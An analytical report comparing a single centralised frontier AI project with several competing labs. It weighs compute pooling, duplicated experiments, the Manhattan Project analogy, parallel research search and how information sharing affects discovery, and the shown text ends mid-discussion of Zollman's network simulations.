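# One AI Lab or Several: Effects on Innovation, Compute Efficiency, Secrecy and Safety

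## The choice and how to compare the options fairly

A handful of competing companies train the most capable AI models. Each raises its own money, obtains its own chips, hires its own researchers and keeps much of what it learns secret. Some officials and researchers want to replace this arrangement with a centralised project, a single organisation that would do all frontier development within a country, an alliance or the world. Others expect several competing labs to discover more, or fear the power that a single one would hold. The choice affects how fast AI advances, how much computing goes to duplicated work, how well dangerous knowledge stays secret and how much care developers take. People also disagree about which effects are good. Some want faster progress, while others would consider a slowdown the best reason to centralise.

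### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Its scarcest resource is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run models. The compute estimates below cover the five largest American labs and come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the AI industry. They are given in units of the H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

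| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top two is close to a guess. The list also includes only American labs. The leading Chinese labs are frontier developers too under the definition in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), because their models compete globally even though the labs have less compute.

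A lab combines compute with data and methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as running huge amounts of text, images and other examples through a network of simple connected units and adjusting the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. The resulting connection strengths are the model weights, and anyone who can copy the file containing them has the model. Much of the work happens before the final training run, which produces the model that the lab releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and about half for research and training. In 2024 research and training took a larger share, most of which went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

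Methods are harder to account for than chips. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of those methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the argument about one lab or several depends on this uncertain figure. A good part of the gain probably comes from better training data, so "methods" has to include know-how about data.

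Suppose labs A and B each have 100 units of compute. A finds a training method that halves the compute needed for any given result, so A has 200 units of effective compute while B still has 100. If A publishes the method and B adopts it, B has 200 as well. This is spillover, meaning knowledge from one lab that others come to use, by any route. If A tries to keep the method secret but a departing engineer takes it to B, the effect on B is the same, but this spillover counts as leakage because A tried to prevent it. If B had already found the method independently, there was no spillover, and the two labs duplicated the work of finding it.

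If A and B merge before the discovery, the merged lab has 200 physical units, which become 400 effective units once it has the method. Two separate labs that both have the method also have 400 effective units between them. The merger therefore helps only if B would otherwise have had to wait for the method or rediscover it, or if one training run of 400 effective units is worth more than two of 200. It hurts if the merged lab is less likely to find the method than the separate labs.

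The efficiency gain from a new method can grow with the amount of compute used. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So a lab with more compute gets more out of the same idea. Two changes whose benefits grow with compute make up 88% of the total efficiency gain that the paper extrapolates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very uncertain because it runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If it is even roughly right, though, some of the progress that seems to come from rival labs' inventiveness actually comes from the growth of their data centres.

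### The options

Between open rivalry and a world monopoly there are at least five arrangements to choose from:

- Several free rivals: each lab decides for itself what to train, publish and sell, within ordinary law.
- Several rivals under common rules: the labs stay separate, but a limit on speed or a duty of care binds them all at once.
- Shared research with separate products: the labs do some or all of the research together, and companies adapt the results and compete for customers.
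- One national project: a government merges the country's labs, or closes all but the leader.
- One international project: several governments do the same jointly, in the widest version with both the United States and China inside.

The best-known version of the question comes from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. "Western" in practice means American, because they saw no plausible developer outside the United States and China. They compared one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. They found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but their best guess was that it would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate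 power. They also thought that how well either arrangement is designed matters much more than which one is chosen.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* defines "centralised" narrowly. A co-author explained in the comments on the forum version that it means a single project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Safety rules do not count as centralisation, even if a regulator must approve each new training run. A reader objected that a body with the power to decide who trains what, and when, already has central control. That is a fair point about safety, because a strict regulator and a single lab might slow things down equally. But the narrow definition is much better for studying discovery and duplicated work, because five regulated labs still have five research programmes. It also divides the options in the middle of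 the list above, since a shared research scheme is centralised if the shared part includes all pre-training, however many companies sell the results.

The options also include a small number of projects. In the same discussion, an author later judged that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

Hadshar and Davidson expected a merger of all American compute to speed development up, and expected bureaucracy and the loss of innovation from having fewer projects to slow it down. They did not estimate any of these effects in the note, and listed the balance between them as an open uncertainty. Yet much of their argument depends on that balance. One argument for centralising is that pooling would give the United States a longer lead over China, which would let it slow down at the dangerous moment. That argument disappears if pooling makes American development slower.

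### Rules for a fair comparison

Most bad arguments on this subject, on both sides, compare two worlds that differ in more than the number of labs.

A fair comparison holds total money, staff and compute fixed. The five American labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that recommend social media posts. A government that created a national project could give it some of that remaining compute, and the project would then have far more than the five labs had between them. But the government could give the same chips to the five labs, so the gain would come from requisitioning chips and would not require a merger. Similarly, a project that sold nothing could use for research the compute that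 would otherwise serve customers, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

Speed and lead need separate columns because a merger can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs would reach some capability in 48 months and Chinese labs in 60, a lead of 12 months. A merger brings the American date forward to 40 months. If nothing changes in China, the lead grows to 20 months. If China responds with its own merger and gets there in 48 months, the lead shrinks to 8, even though both countries are faster. A merger that slowed the Americans to 52 months but stopped leaks, and so delayed the Chinese to 70, would widen the lead to 18. Actual leads are short enough for such shifts to matter. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on hacking tests came from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Epoch AI's *Leading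 AI companies* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

When comparing risks, it is better to ask how safe and secure each arrangement would be at the same level of capability, and to count the time gained or lost separately. If one arrangement reaches a given capability a year earlier, comparing the two in the same calendar year sets a stronger system against a weaker one, and the faster arrangement will look more dangerous whatever its merits.

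The number of labs is a separate question from who owns them. A country could have one private monopoly or several state-owned labs. Forethought makes the related point that a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships without creating a single project. So evidence that government agencies buy slowly or pay badly counts against state ownership, but has little bearing on whether one lab is better than five. Similarly, the government could provide government-grade security to several labs, or demand it of them, although people often treat such security as an advantage of a single project.

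Finally, a comparison has to state how many years it covers. Pooling chips can bring benefits within months. If fewer teams mean fewer ideas, that loss takes longer to show, because people don't notice the absence of a method that hasn't been discovered. Commenters on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* disagreed about whether nuclear fusion illustrates this. One held that the field had many small projects in the 1960s and was learning quickly, until advocates of the tokamak, a large doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, won most of the government funding for about half a century and left too little for the alternatives. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and that centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question. But even if the damage the first commenter describes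 was real, a review after five years could not have detected it.

The baseline of several labs is also changing, and within five years it might effectively be two. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

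### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

The usual argument for a single project is historical. The Manhattan Project took the atomic bomb from laboratory physics to a working weapon in about three years, suggesting that concentrating the work speeds it up. In 2024, the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (both cited in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

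Comparing the Manhattan Project's speed with that of earlier work doesn't isolate the effect of centralisation, because the budget also grew from almost nothing. In 1939 and 1940 university scientists did most of the American work, largely with money from private foundations, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010*. The first federal outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which is more than 350,000 times as much. One commenter on the Forethought note called this a case of doing the thing at all versus not doing it. The commenter's main point is right, although describing the earlier effort as basically zero groups and zero dollars is unfair to the teams at Columbia, Berkeley, Minnesota and Virginia.

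AI in 2026 already has funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Anthropic, one of the five labs, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. American consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so the entire Manhattan Project cost about $40 billion in today's money. A national AI project could redirect the labs' spending, and perhaps add to it, but it could not repeat the Manhattan Project's jump from $6,000.

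The atomic bomb project and frontier AI also differ in ownership. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls them polar opposites because the US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, whereas private companies built frontier AI. The bomb project was centralised, state-run, lavishly funded and carried out in wartime, so its success cannot show which of these four conditions was responsible.

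The bomb project was also less unified than the analogy suggests. American review committees reported in May and July 1941 that they did not expect uranium research to produce a weapon soon. The push that turned it into a serious programme came from a separate British group, the MAUD Committee. Within days of the July report, it sent over a draft arguing that about ten kilograms of the right uranium isotope would make a bomb, in roughly two years. In May 1942 the American leaders could not tell which of four ways of producing bomb material was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. The institutions behind the methods competed hard for selection that autumn, and the Department of Energy says this rivalry added to the sense of urgency. The leadership considered relying only on Berkeley's electromagnetic method until James Conant, the president of Harvard, talked them out of it.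 Even then, the project kept two routes to a bomb, uranium and plutonium, and three enrichment technologies, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* The MAUD group had dismissed plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

A fair test would have split the same $2.2 billion and the same scientists among, say, three independent bomb laboratories to see which arrangement finished first, but nobody ran one. Three laboratories might well have done worse, because enrichment plants had to be huge to produce anything useful, and a third of the money might have bought no bomb. For AI, we similarly don't know how much more one lab can do with a very large block of compute than several labs can do with the same chips divided among them.

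## What pooling compute would gain

Any gain from a merger has to come from using the labs' existing chips better, because merging adds no new ones. The merged lab could use them together for a training run too big for any single lab, or it could avoid repeating experiments that several labs would each have done.

### How large the pool would be

The median estimates for the five big American labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 3.5 times what OpenAI had and ten times what SpaceXAI had. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at that date, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would take about eleven months to reach the pooled total on its own.

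*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considered a larger project, in which the US government takes over private AI compute and spends the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4%, about $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo programme (0.8%, $244 billion). Berg and Ho estimated the project's training compute in two ways. Three years of Apollo-scale spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and two years earlier than the trend in training compute would reach that level. Pooling without extra money would multiply the largest project's compute four or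 five times and bring the date forward by about one year.

Data centre construction has since overtaken much of this. By mid-2026 the companies that own the largest cloud data centres were on course to invest $770 billion that year and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is more than three times the Apollo-scale budget, though not all of it goes to frontier AI. If OpenAI quadruples its compute twice more, it alone will have about 28 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, roughly the scale that in 2025 looked like two years' work for a national project. The company's own power forecast implies somewhat less.

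Power is a tighter limit than Berg and Ho thought. They calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which the gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. But The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the 15 million in the world at the start of 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million would need more than 18. OpenAI's disclosed power figures suggest nearer 29, although newer chips will bring that down. Part of the gap seems to arise because Berg and Ho assumed 40% utilisation when calculating power, since 7.4 divided by 0.4 is 18.5. A national pool would also have to be spread across dozens of sites, because no single site will come close to holding 27 million. Epoch AI's tracking, reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, shows no data centre meaningfully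 larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and SpaceXAI's target for that site is about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

### How labs divide their research compute

How much a merger saves depends on how the labs were using their chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data and unreleased models.

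The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. These gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortised" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over those years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. It then priced the final run of each model that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The largest expense was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million for GPT-4.5, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion total. The "about 10%" figure is therefore a central estimate with wide uncertainty.

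The spending figures for the Chinese companies are firmer, because both sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. The cost of their final runs is less certain. Denain and Wu estimated it by dividing the number of operations in each run by what a chip manages in an hour of real use, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They matched each year's spending with models released a quarter later, since companies pay for the work before the model appears. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run costs, and excluding it lowers the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs to about 12%. All three percentages are also shares of spending, not of operations performed. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle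 more often.

One well-measured case is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), two of whom work at the institute, added up the chip-hours behind Olmo 3 and found that final runs took 17.8%. For an earlier generation of the institute's models, final runs took about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra stages of training that newer models go through, each with its own trial and error. In the stage where developers try out different mixtures of training data, 97.5% of the compute went to development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Moshi, a speech model, with the final run taking between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and the phase of training.

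### What a merger of three labs would free

If three labs each have 100 units of research compute and spend 10 on a final run, merging them would replace three final runs with one and free 20 of the 300 units, or 6.7%. If final runs took 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax, the saving would be 15%. For three equal labs, the saving is two thirds of the share spent on final runs, so it is small when that share is small. These estimates are generous, because the three models were not identical and the merged lab may want more than one.

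The other 270 units go to experiments. Suppose some fraction of each lab's experiments duplicates work at the other two. The merged lab does that work once, which frees two thirds of the compute the three labs used for it.

| Share of experiments that all three labs repeat | Units freed, out of 300 | Share of all research compute | Distinct work after the merger, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
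| None | 20 | 6.7% | 1.07 times |
| 10% | 38 | 12.7% | 1.15 times |
| 50% | 110 | 36.7% | 1.58 times |
| 80% | 164 | 54.7% | 2.21 times |

If the repetition rate is 50% rather than 10%, pooling frees another 72 units of compute, far more than eliminating all the duplicate final runs would. Nobody outside the labs can observe the repetition rate, because the labs keep their experiment logs private.

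There are reasons to think labs repeat many of each other's experiments. Every lab has to choose its own mixture of training data, and Olmo 3 shows how much compute that takes. A lab that can't see its rivals' failures will presumably repeat many of them. But two experiments with the same purpose may not be interchangeable, because a result from one network design and dataset may not hold for another. Denain and Wu looked for indirect evidence of repetition. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The data cover only three companies, have wide error bars and include a video model that complicates the comparison, so they are very weak evidence about repetition among the leaders.

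### Diminishing returns and stepping on toes

Research output grows more slowly than compute. If it grows with the square root of compute, tripling one lab's compute makes its research 1.73 times as fast, so a 36-month programme takes about 21 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast labs should develop AI, gives an example with the same exponent, in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The square root is a convenient assumption rather than a measurement.

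Growth economists call one cause of diminishing returns the "stepping on toes" effect. People who do research at the same time get in one another's way, mostly by chasing the same discovery, so twice the effort yields less than twice the discoveries. In Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, the rate of discovery is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda). The effect is absent when λ is 1, and when λ is ½ the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the same exponent in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and call it a parallelisation penalty.

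A merger can solve only part of this problem. It can eliminate duplicate experiments, but an experiment whose design depends on another's result still can't begin until that result is in. Berg and Ho make this point about the national project they describe, where scaling up takes a series of trial runs that need time no matter how many chips are available.

The figure of 1.73 is also easy to misuse. It compares one lab with the same lab three times as large, whereas before a merger the other two labs are hard at work too. Suppose their findings reach the first lab promptly. Then it already has the benefit of everybody's work, and a merger gains only what the table shows. After taking square roots, that is a speed-up of 1.07 times at 10% repetition and 1.26 times at 50%. If nothing ever passes between the labs, the first lab gets the full 1.73. Real labs are somewhere in between, depending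 on how fast knowledge travels. (All this assumes that crowding affects the whole field equally. If it mostly happens inside large organisations, three separate labs could discover more than one merged lab, and the gain could turn into a loss.)

The full 1.73 would not last either. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a lab that jumps ahead reaches the hard ones sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort, meaning staff and chips together, has been tripling every year. A merger that triples a lab's effort therefore gives it today what it would have had anyway in a year. Under that assumption, the merged lab in the model never gets more than a year ahead of where it would have been without the merger. With square-root returns, the lead is about six months after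 one year and nearly nine after two, and it then slowly approaches twelve. A different λ changes how quickly the lead builds up but not the cap. Berg and Ho's estimate for consolidation alone was also about a year, although they based it on trends in chips.

The cap would fail if AI systems did enough of the research themselves, because a lead could then help produce a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this happens if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% and rising. The figure may already be a good deal higher. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Past the threshold, a head start of a few months could grow into a much longer one, so even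 a modest gain from pooling would be important, and alarming to anyone worried about the speed of AI progress.

### Compute or researchers

A merger pools people as well as chips, while sharing only data centres would leave the research teams unchanged. The value of pooling chips alone depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, clever experimental design can make up for having fewer chips. If it is near zero, adding staff without chips, or chips without staff, achieves almost nothing.

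Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and they measured how far the labs shifted towards it. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. Larger models need larger tests, so they made a second estimate that counted the experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its newest models, instead of raw compute. That estimate was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero.

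So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. Wu's later work with Denain suggests that experiments and other development use several times as much compute as final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter here, but Whitfill and Wu say that a ratio that changed over time could badly distort their near-zero estimate, and the Olmo figures suggest that it does change.

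If the near-zero version is right, a merged lab that triples its research compute and also trains models three times as large can run only as many near-full-size experiments as before. It can use the added compute for the bigger model or for more experiments, but not both. OpenAI seems to have had a version of this problem in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) infers that the company built GPT-5 on a smaller scale because applying its new training methods to a larger model would have taken more experiments than it had compute or time for, given the pressure from rivals to release something.

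Newer work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence and called Whitfill and Wu's 2025 result inconclusive. Meanwhile, modellers choose assumptions that suit the question they are studying. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out but warns that it could be a bottleneck.

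A cruder approach is to estimate how much each input matters from its share of a lab's budget, since a lab that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute is the rest, tripling the chips while keeping the same staff would roughly double research effort (3 to the power ⅔ is 2.08), before allowing for duplicated work. Labour accounts for more of the spending in research generally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts its share at about 70%, in which case tripling everything else gives only 1.4 times the effort. Both calculations rely on managers' judgments of what each input contributes, which can be wrong.

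One argument favors a single large block of compute even when the total stays the same. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Consistent with this, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Three smaller labs might each test such an idea, see a slight benefit and drop it. A smooth square-root curve doesn't account for that possibility, so it may understate what a large merged lab could find.

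### How the estimate can go wrong

The 6.1 million H100 equivalents include chips that serve customers as well as chips used for research. The most common mistake is to count them all as research chips. OpenAI's split is about even, so comparing the whole pool with only OpenAI's research half gives a sevenfold gain, while the like-for-like figure is 3.5. The split also differs between labs and shifts quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving customers, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

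Pooled chips would be less useful than their total in H100 equivalents suggests, because that unit compares only the number of simple operations each chip can theoretically perform. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, and Google and Nvidia chips made up the rest, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia. Engineers have to rework software to move it between makes of chip, and a single training run spread over distant sites has to keep passing data between them. These problems affect experiments less, since a small job can stay on one make of chip in one building. Experiments take most of the research compute, so imperfect pooling is a smaller problem than it may seem, unless the labs merged mainly to do a giant training run.

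Labs already pool some compute without merging. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its rival SpaceXAI. The lab that values chips most can rent them and still compete with their owner.

The effect on investment is the hardest to estimate. Much of the money for compute comes from investors betting on one lab against the others. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. SpaceX raised $86 billion in its share sale in June 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that Anthropic's own sale could raise up to $100 billion more. A government could match such sums, and a private monopoly might attract investors with the prospect of monopoly profits. But neither is certain to, and a modest shortfall could cancel the savings. At 10% repetition, the three-lab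 merger frees 12.7% of research compute, so it gains nothing if the merged lab ends up with 13% less compute than the three would have had. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace 13% is about six weeks' growth. At 50% repetition, the merger would break even if the merged lab's compute fell five months behind.

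## Whether several independent teams discover more than one

Some of the repeated work that this report has so far counted as waste is closer to insurance. When nobody knows which method will work, a second team with a different method raises the chance that somebody succeeds.

### Parallel search

The economist Richard Nelson worked out the logic at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the main example from Nelson's 1961 paper, the development of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The developer can build several prototypes at once but finishes only one, choosing a good one if there is any.

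| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

Developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one. The second costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it often spares the developer a poor design. Each further prototype shortens development but raises its total cost. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number, and concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

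Nelson's earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel development most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only for ideas whose benefits show up in small experiments, because an idea that helps only at large scale needs an expensive prototype.

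Many research problems are closer to all-or-nothing than the fighter was. If three independent approaches each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.66. For n independent approaches that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In this example, the second approach adds 0.21 to the chance of success, the third adds 0.15, and a fourth would add 0.10.

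This gain shrinks if the teams share assumptions. Suppose all three approaches depend on the same belief about training data, and that belief has an even chance of being true. Each approach succeeds with probability 0.6 if the belief is true and fails if it is false. Each still has a 0.3 chance of success overall, but the three are now more likely to fail together.

The gain also shrinks if dividing the money makes each team weaker. The table shows two possibilities, one where a team's chance of success rises with the square root of its budget and one where it rises in proportion to the budget.

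| Arrangement | Each team's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One team with the whole budget | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three teams, each with that same budget | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a shared assumption | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Three teams with a third of the budget each, square-root returns | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| The same, with a shared assumption | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Three teams with a third of the budget each, proportional returns | 0.10 | 0.27 |

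The figure of 0.66 assumes three times the budget of the first row, which breaks the rule that total resources should stay fixed. Only the last three rows can be fairly compared with the first. Their results range from a useful gain to a small loss, and splitting the budget breaks even when each team has a 0.11 chance of success. If a project has a minimum size, as uranium enrichment did, a team with a third of the budget may have no chance of success.

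Shared assumptions are probably common in AI, where nearly all the leading language models use the Transformer. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* says that many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, and that this is partly true even in applied fields where companies keep a lot secret. Teams that read the same papers are likely to favour the same approaches. The pursuit of profit can increase this duplication. In the model of *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may do too much of it.

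### Whether one lab can run the search itself

This arithmetic also applies within a single company, since one lab can fund three teams. Scherer mentions that Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the electric lamp's filament, and that the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for nylon and pursued five of them further.

A single management can also choose the order in which to build prototypes. Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. The developer could instead build one at a time, starting another only if the last is poor. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any plan in the first table, but takes 65.7 months. It is better than the parallel plans only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

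Plans that combine parallel and sequential projects can do well too. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the manager wants a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with 6 projects and, until one works, tries 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 more in the following periods. Rival labs that hide their failures from one another can't follow such a schedule.

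The usual reply is that a single management tends to stop the projects it doubts, leaving no rival to prove it wrong. How much this matters depends on how well managers can judge an approach in advance. If they judge well, stopping doubtful projects saves money. If they do no better than chance, a lab that keeps only one of its three approaches reduces its chance of success from 0.66 to 0.30, unless the savings make the remaining approach stronger.

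The Manhattan Project is evidence for both sides. Scherer counts five approaches to producing bomb material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and finds that four of them reached production. (The Department of Energy's history counts four at the start.) The experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943, so their advance judgment was poor, but the project's leaders knew this and pursued several at once. Having one management also made it easier to combine the methods. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* describes a design in which material passed from one of the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to another, which three competing companies would have found hard to arrange.

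The same leaders also dropped a method that later proved useful. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it, one of the two best options. They cancelled its production plant in November 1942, and according to the Nuclear Museum the Army ended its support in January 1944. The machine used a huge amount of energy and broke down after short runs, so dropping it was probably right when the bomb had to be ready in a few years. But Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income countries. A rival team that kept working on it would have been useful mainly after the war.

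Another argument for several labs is that the best of them is likely to be better run than a single project would be. The speed of research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run first, how to fix a failing training run and which internal tools to build. If there are several labs, investors, customers and staff can move towards the best one, whereas a single project has only its own management. If management quality follows a bell curve, the best of five labs is typically 1.16 standard deviations above average. If each standard deviation yields 30% more research from the same resources, the best of the five does about 36% more than an average lab.

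That 36% is an upper limit. While the five labs have equal resources, their combined output is only what five labs of average management would produce. The gain appears as chips and people move to the best-run lab, or as the others copy it. SpaceXAI's lease of a whole data centre to Anthropic shows that chips can move between rivals, but markets reward revenue and persuasive fundraising as well as good research. If a government knew which lab was best run, it could merge the labs under that lab's management and get most of the benefit immediately. But if that management later got worse, the government would have nothing to compare it with.

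### Groups that share slowly

Real labs share some information with each other but not all of it, so it matters how much communication helps a group search. Several philosophers and social scientists have studied this, and some found that groups do better when their members know less about each other's work.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* simulates researchers who choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works 50.1% of the time, but they think it may be only 49.9%. In each round they use the treatment they believe is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Only trials of B produce evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck turns everyone against B, the group stops learning and stays wrong. When everyone hears everything,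 misleading results reach the whole group at once. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

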